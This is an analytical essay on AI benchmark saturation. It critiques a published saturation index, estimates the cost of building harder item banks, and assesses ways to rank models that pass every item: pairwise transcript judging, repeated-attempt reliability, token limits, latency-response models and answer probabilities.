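Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n in the standard error, instead of the usual n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. But this means a 500-question test counts as if it had only about 22 questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. The usual formula would give 0.14.

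The next table repeats this calculation for all five of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth | Published index | Index with the usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
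| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. The usual formula ranked the benchmarks in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, out of the study's five. I would therefore trust the ranking more than the count of 29.

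The categories also fit poorly with the study's own significance test, under which two scores are indistinguishable if R is at most 1.96. At R = 1.96, the index is only 0.02, which counts as low saturation. The index reaches the high category only when the gap is less than 0.6 standard errors. With the usual formula, for example, the index for MATH-500 falls to the low category, even though R is 1.4 and the top models remain statistically indistinguishable.

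The formula also wrongly treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. On MATH-500, the best model failed four questions and the fifth-best failed nine. If those nine include the four that the best model failed, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.72.

The index also doesn't measure distance from the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, but its top scores are about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, with the top models tied well below the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have many unsolved questions.

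Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions released in 2025, is the slowest in the table to lose its top end. The scores of its top five models were still far apart when Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, and the separation is even clearer with the usual standard error. This doesn't show how long the exam will remain useful for testing the strongest models, because the leader could be improving quickly even with a wide gap between first and fifth place.

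### Age, secrecy, size and authorship

Saturation was slightly more common among older benchmarks, as would be expected if benchmarks wear out. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a model that included several properties together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation.

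The weak trend is less surprising if most of the loss happens within the first two years, as the ECI calculation suggests for steep benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may also hide part of the trend, because Akhtar and colleagues included only those with reasonably current leaderboards, and evaluators probably stop updating an old benchmark's leaderboard once everyone has solved it.

The study found no clear benefit from keeping the test questions private and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. That is plausible, since models can improve enough to answer questions they have never seen. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four would be saturated.

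Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. If MATH-500 had 10,000 questions and the same top scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.68. More questions help separate models of similar ability, but they don't make the hardest question any harder. They therefore make an adaptive test more precise but do little to raise the highest ability it can measure.

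Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is the most encouraging result for someone building an item bank, but the evidence is modest because the groups differed in age and authorship was not a consistent predictor in the joint model. Experts also wrote MATH-500, so expert authorship probably helps mainly when it produces harder questions.

Saturation can also go unnoticed if evaluators report only average scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

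### What it takes to replace the top

Regular updates don't necessarily keep an item bank hard enough to separate the strongest models. LiveBench replaces questions to limit leaks, but its top models were nearly tied in Akhtar and colleagues' data. If new questions are only as hard as the old ones, they make memorization less useful without increasing the bank's maximum difficulty.

Building harder items takes time. METR released its original suite in March 2025 and the enlarged one ten months later, which is two and a half doublings at the four-month rate. The 73 new tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection, and had passed quality checks, but the number of long tasks with a measured human time fell from six to five.

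Checking test items is also slow. OpenAI's expert review for SWE-bench Verified took about ten reviews per task kept and still missed many faulty tasks. SWE-bench Pro, the suggested replacement, lost most of its headroom within eight months. Epoch AI's corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about three months.

When people have to complete each task so that it can be timed, the hours needed per item grow as fast as the models' time horizon. If that horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and a suite that now needs 30-hour tasks will then need 240-hour tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks would go from 1,800 hours to 14,400, or about seven working years. These totals assume that everyone succeeds and exclude the time spent writing the tasks.

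Hiring more people reduces the calendar time only up to a point, because a single attempt at a 240-hour task takes six working weeks. After about 18 months of progress at this rate, the tasks needed would be almost 700 hours long, and one attempt would take four months, as long as the frontier takes to double. METR can estimate task lengths instead of measuring them, but the estimates are noisy. Automatic searches can find harder items much more quickly if a program can write and score the items, but this is easier for short instructions than for month-long projects.

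A tester could also aim well above the current frontier. If a benchmark takes a year to build and should last another year, its difficulty has to start 28 ECI points above the strongest model. At a slope of 0.21, that model would score about 0.3%. The tester could learn almost nothing about the new items from existing models, and would have to guess how long the items will last, as with ARC-AGI-3.

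## Telling apart models that solve every item

Harder items take months to build and check. Until they are ready, a tester can compare models that pass every item by how they reach their answers, how often they pass on repeated attempts, how much time or text they need, and how much probability they give the correct option. Any of these measures can rank the models, but the ranking reflects ability only if harder items would produce the same one. Otherwise it reflects some other quality, such as efficiency or style.

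### Judging correct transcripts

A transcript records a model's work on an item, including its reasoning, messages and tool calls. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether correct transcripts from easy items predict ability on hard ones. Nobody can check such predictions on a test that has no hard items left, so the researchers simulated saturation with past models:

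1. They grouped models by half-year of release. The targets are eight models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The references are seven or eight models from the half-year before each group.
2. In science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, they counted an item as saturated if the three strongest references all passed it.
3. They sampled up to 100 saturated items per domain, spread over the range of difficulty, and kept only the correct transcripts.
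4. They measured each target's true ability on the remaining, harder items, using a two-parameter model with a guessing floor.

They then compared four ways to estimate a target's ability from its transcripts, each fitted to the references. The first uses simple features such as length, hedging words and the number of tool calls, and the second uses embeddings. In absolute scoring, a language model rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two correct transcripts for the same item and judges which came from the more capable model. The baseline gives every target the average ability of the references, since equal scores give no basis for any other estimate.

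| Squared error in | Baseline | Simple features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| All four domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a typical error of about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Its squared error was about 5.3 times smaller. Across all domains together, it was the only method that clearly beat the baseline in a test that also penalises unstable predictions. Within single domains, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and have more room to differ.

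Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error of pairwise judging from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This could be a problem for frontier models, whose developers often don't disclose the reasoning. But when the researchers hid every model's reasoning and tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six.

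The researchers checked the predictions against harder items, so these results are good evidence that transcripts can reveal the same ability as harder items. However, the simulated saturation was mild, because a target could still fail an item that the three strongest references had passed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only items that every reference and target had passed, which is closer to comparing models with all-correct records. The next table gives the error of pairwise judging as a multiple of the baseline's error.

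| Domain | Three strongest references passed | Every model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Maths | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |

Under the stricter rule, pairwise judging kept a large advantage in coding but did no better than the baseline in science. Part of the change comes from re-estimating the models' abilities, which the researchers had to do because the set of harder items had grown.

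### A judge calibrated on weaker models

A judge's preferences don't come in units of ability, so the researchers calibrated them on pairs of references. If a judge prefers the target to a reference in w of n comparisons, the log-odds of a preference are approximately

ℓ = ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

Comparisons between references show how much ℓ changes per unit of ability. Call this sensitivity k. The target's estimated ability is then

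reference's ability + ℓ/k

If the judge prefers the target in 150 of 200 comparisons and k is 0.5, ℓ is 1.09, which puts the target 2.2 units above the reference.

This procedure can extrapolate badly. If the target is far above every reference, the judge may prefer it every time, and the added 1s in the formula then determine the estimate. With k = 0.5, winning all 20 comparisons puts the target 6.1 units above the reference, while winning all 200 puts it 10.6 units above. Winning every comparison therefore creates the same problem as answering every item correctly. The procedure also combines these estimates with a prior centred on the references' average, which pulls down a strong target's estimate.

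The sensitivity k may not hold for stronger models either. It describes how the judge reacts to differences among the references, and the judge is one of the three strongest references, so it may not recognise what makes a better model's solution better. In one example, the judge compared answers to a physics question from GLM-5.2 and the much weaker gpt-oss-20b. It correctly chose GLM-5.2's answer because it included a derivation, but missed a false statement in that derivation. A stronger model that answered the same question in one line might have lost.

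Such a failure occurred with the first reasoning models. For early 2025, the mathematics judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024 that does not reason at length before answering. It underestimated all five reasoning models among the targets, including DeepSeek-R1, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the other three targets. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of it.

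The researchers tested five half-years in both maths and science, from early 2024 to early 2026. In four of these ten cases, pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline:

| Case | Error of pairwise judging | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maths, early 2025 | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Maths, early 2026 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In the two ties, the comparisons probably had so little weight that the estimates reverted to the references' average. Collecting more transcripts doesn't reliably reduce the error. In maths for early 2026, the error grew as the judge was given more items, which suggests a consistent bias.

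The researchers found no sign that the error of pairwise judging grows as targets rise further above the strongest reference, but they tested only a narrow range. By their overall estimates, no target in science, coding or cybersecurity was more than about 0.8 units above its strongest reference. When they predicted the science ability of the early-2026 targets from older references, the error rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 10.39 with references from 2023. The error also grew when the targets were older than the references, so judging may be less accurate for any unfamiliar model, not only a stronger one.

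### Reliability over repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can link old models to new items. They can also separate strong models on old items, because the stronger model should fail less often. For example, pass rates of 99% and 99.9% have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9, a difference of 2.3 logits.

Detecting this difference takes many attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about

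n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent attempts, where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates. This gives roughly 1,050 attempts per model, in which the weaker model should fail about ten times and the stronger one once. Two models that are also 2.3 logits apart, but with pass rates of 50% and 91%, need only about 16 attempts each. Separating 99.9% from 99.99% takes over 10,000.

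If a model passes every attempt, its record gives only a lower bound on its pass rate. With 95% confidence, about 300 straight passes show that the rate is above 99%, and about 3,000 show that it is above 99.9%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for such a record, although the true pass rate may be below 1.

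The figure of 1,050 also assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts at the same item usually have similar outcomes, because some items are harder for the model than others. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in the average pass rate over M items with N attempts each:

variance = (variance between items + average variance of one attempt / N) / M

More attempts per item reduce only the second term in the brackets. In the simulated example with 20 items and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is 0.073. A tester who treated the 400 attempts as independent would report 0.025.

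If the tester makes N attempts at each item and any two attempts at the same item have a correlation of r, the total number of attempts must be multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r. With ten attempts per item and r = 0.5, the 1,050 attempts become about 5,800, spread over 580 items. If every attempt at an item has the same outcome, repetition adds nothing and the tester needs about 1,050 different items. This adjustment applies when the tester is generalizing to similar items outside the bank. More attempts at each item are enough to compare two models on only the items in the bank.

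In practice, outcomes cluster strongly by task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of several models on auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs on about 5% of them, but it did so on 44%. Repeated runs can also separate models with nearly equal single-attempt pass rates. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of single attempts, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed all eight runs on 18% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none.

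A model's rank by reliability can therefore differ from its rank by average pass rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on the estimated chance of passing all 20. Repeated runs add little information about a model whose outcome on each task hardly varies, as *CausalDS* (2026) found for GPT-6 Astra on a small set of data-science tasks.

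It is doubtful whether reliability on easy items measures the same ability as harder items, although the Rasch formula assumes that it does. The rare failures of a very strong model may come from formatting mistakes, tool crashes or faulty items, which need not become rarer as ability rises. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as independent of raw capability.

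Even consistency is hard to reduce to one number. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents by the number of steps they took, the commands they used and the code they submitted. Variation in the number of steps correlated at only 0.14 with variation in the commands, and essentially not at all with variation in the code.

Reliability matters for harder items that consist of many easy steps. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model with a 99% chance of success on each step completes the task 37% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance completes it 90% of the time. This assumes that steps fail independently and that the model can't correct its mistakes. Roughly ten runs per model could separate the two, but ten runs of 100 steps are about as much work as the 1,050 single-step attempts per model that it would otherwise take.

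### Limits on time, tokens and money

A tester can make solved items difficult again by limiting the resources a model may use. Suppose models A and B pass every item with no limit on output length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per item, A passes 30% and B passes 80%. A dozen independent attempts per model would be enough to detect this difference.

The result shows that B needs less text, but not that it would do better on harder items without the limit. A may need more text because it checks its work more thoroughly, and those checks may let it solve problems that B can't. The ranking could also reverse at a limit of 5,000 tokens. A tester should therefore report the limit with the score and calibrate the limited items separately from the originals.

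Response time and price also depend on things outside the model. A provider can halve its price, and faster hardware can shorten response times without changing the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed 866 responses from each of four models. Grok 4 had the lowest median time, at 32 seconds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean, because some of Grok 4's responses took several minutes. The times included platform delays, so they don't measure the models' own speed.

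Psychometricians have studied the relation between speed and accuracy in people for decades. In 2007, Wim van der Linden proposed a model that estimates speed and ability together, which *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, describes. One version of its formula for the response time T is

ln T = ω − φτ + random error

Here ω is the time the item typically demands, on a logarithmic scale, τ is the examinee's speed, and φ is how strongly speed affects the time on that item. Whether the answer is correct depends on ability θ, through an ordinary item response formula. Speed and ability may be correlated across examinees, which connects response time to correctness.

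For models with all-correct records, this correlation determines the ranking. Suppose speed and ability both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Given only a model's speed τ, its expected ability is ρτ, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is −0.6, expected ability is 1.2 for a slow model with τ = −2 and 0 for a model of average speed. An all-correct record raises both estimates, but any difference between them comes from speed.

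In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models, using the length of the written reasoning in place of time. They tested more than 80 open models on four mathematics benchmarks, and on all four, more capable models tended to write longer reasoning. Some items that barely separated the models by accuracy still separated them by length, which makes the method attractive for a saturated test.

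Length contained useful information about ability. When Xu and colleagues predicted answers to held-out questions, the average error was 0.183 with length and 0.269 without it. But they chose those questions at random rather than choosing harder ones.

Using length can also rank a model above one that solved more problems. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a version of Qwen3 with 14 correct answers ranked above another with 15 because it wrote longer reasoning. The method assumes that ability and length have the same relation in every model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when a model writes at length and still gets the answer wrong. It would also fail if developers trained a stronger model to reason more briefly, and the method would then underestimate that model's ability.

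A token limit favors models that reason briefly, while the joint model, when fitted to these data, gives higher scores to those that reason at length. The two methods could therefore rank two models that both solve every item in opposite orders. A tester would have to check either ranking against harder items, as the transcript researchers did, before using it as a measure of ability.

### Answer probabilities as graded responses

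On multiple-choice items, two models can choose the same correct options with different confidence. Takayama and Shimizu's framework uses this information by treating the probability of the correct option as a fraction of a pass. Suppose two models answer ten Rasch items with b = 2 correctly. One gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 each time, and the other 0.99. The estimated ability is the value at which the predicted chance of a pass equals that probability:

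θ = 2 + ln(0.90/0.10) = 4.20

θ = 2 + ln(0.99/0.01) = 6.60

Both estimates are finite, and the models are no longer tied. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, probabilities also gave more precise ability estimates than passes and failures did, but the simulations relied on the same favourable assumptions as their item calibration results.

However, a model can become more confident without becoming more able. Halving its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This makes the model more confident without changing which option it ranks first. With four options and the three wrong ones equally likely, a probability of 0.90 for the correct option becomes 0.996, and the estimated ability rises from 4.20 to 7.49. Training that makes a model more confident could raise its score in the same way, even if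 it didn't help the model solve harder problems.

In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU results, the 22 models with both kinds of record tended to get higher ability estimates from passes and failures than from probabilities. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 gets 0.6 of a pass when scored by probability, but a full pass when scored as pass or fail. If a tester scored a new model by its probabilities and the old ones by passes and failures, the new model could look weaker than it is.

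For many frontier models, these probabilities are unavailable or don't reflect the answer the model would give after reasoning. The tester then has to estimate the model's chance of passing by running it repeatedly, which again takes thousands of attempts when that chance is near 99.9%.
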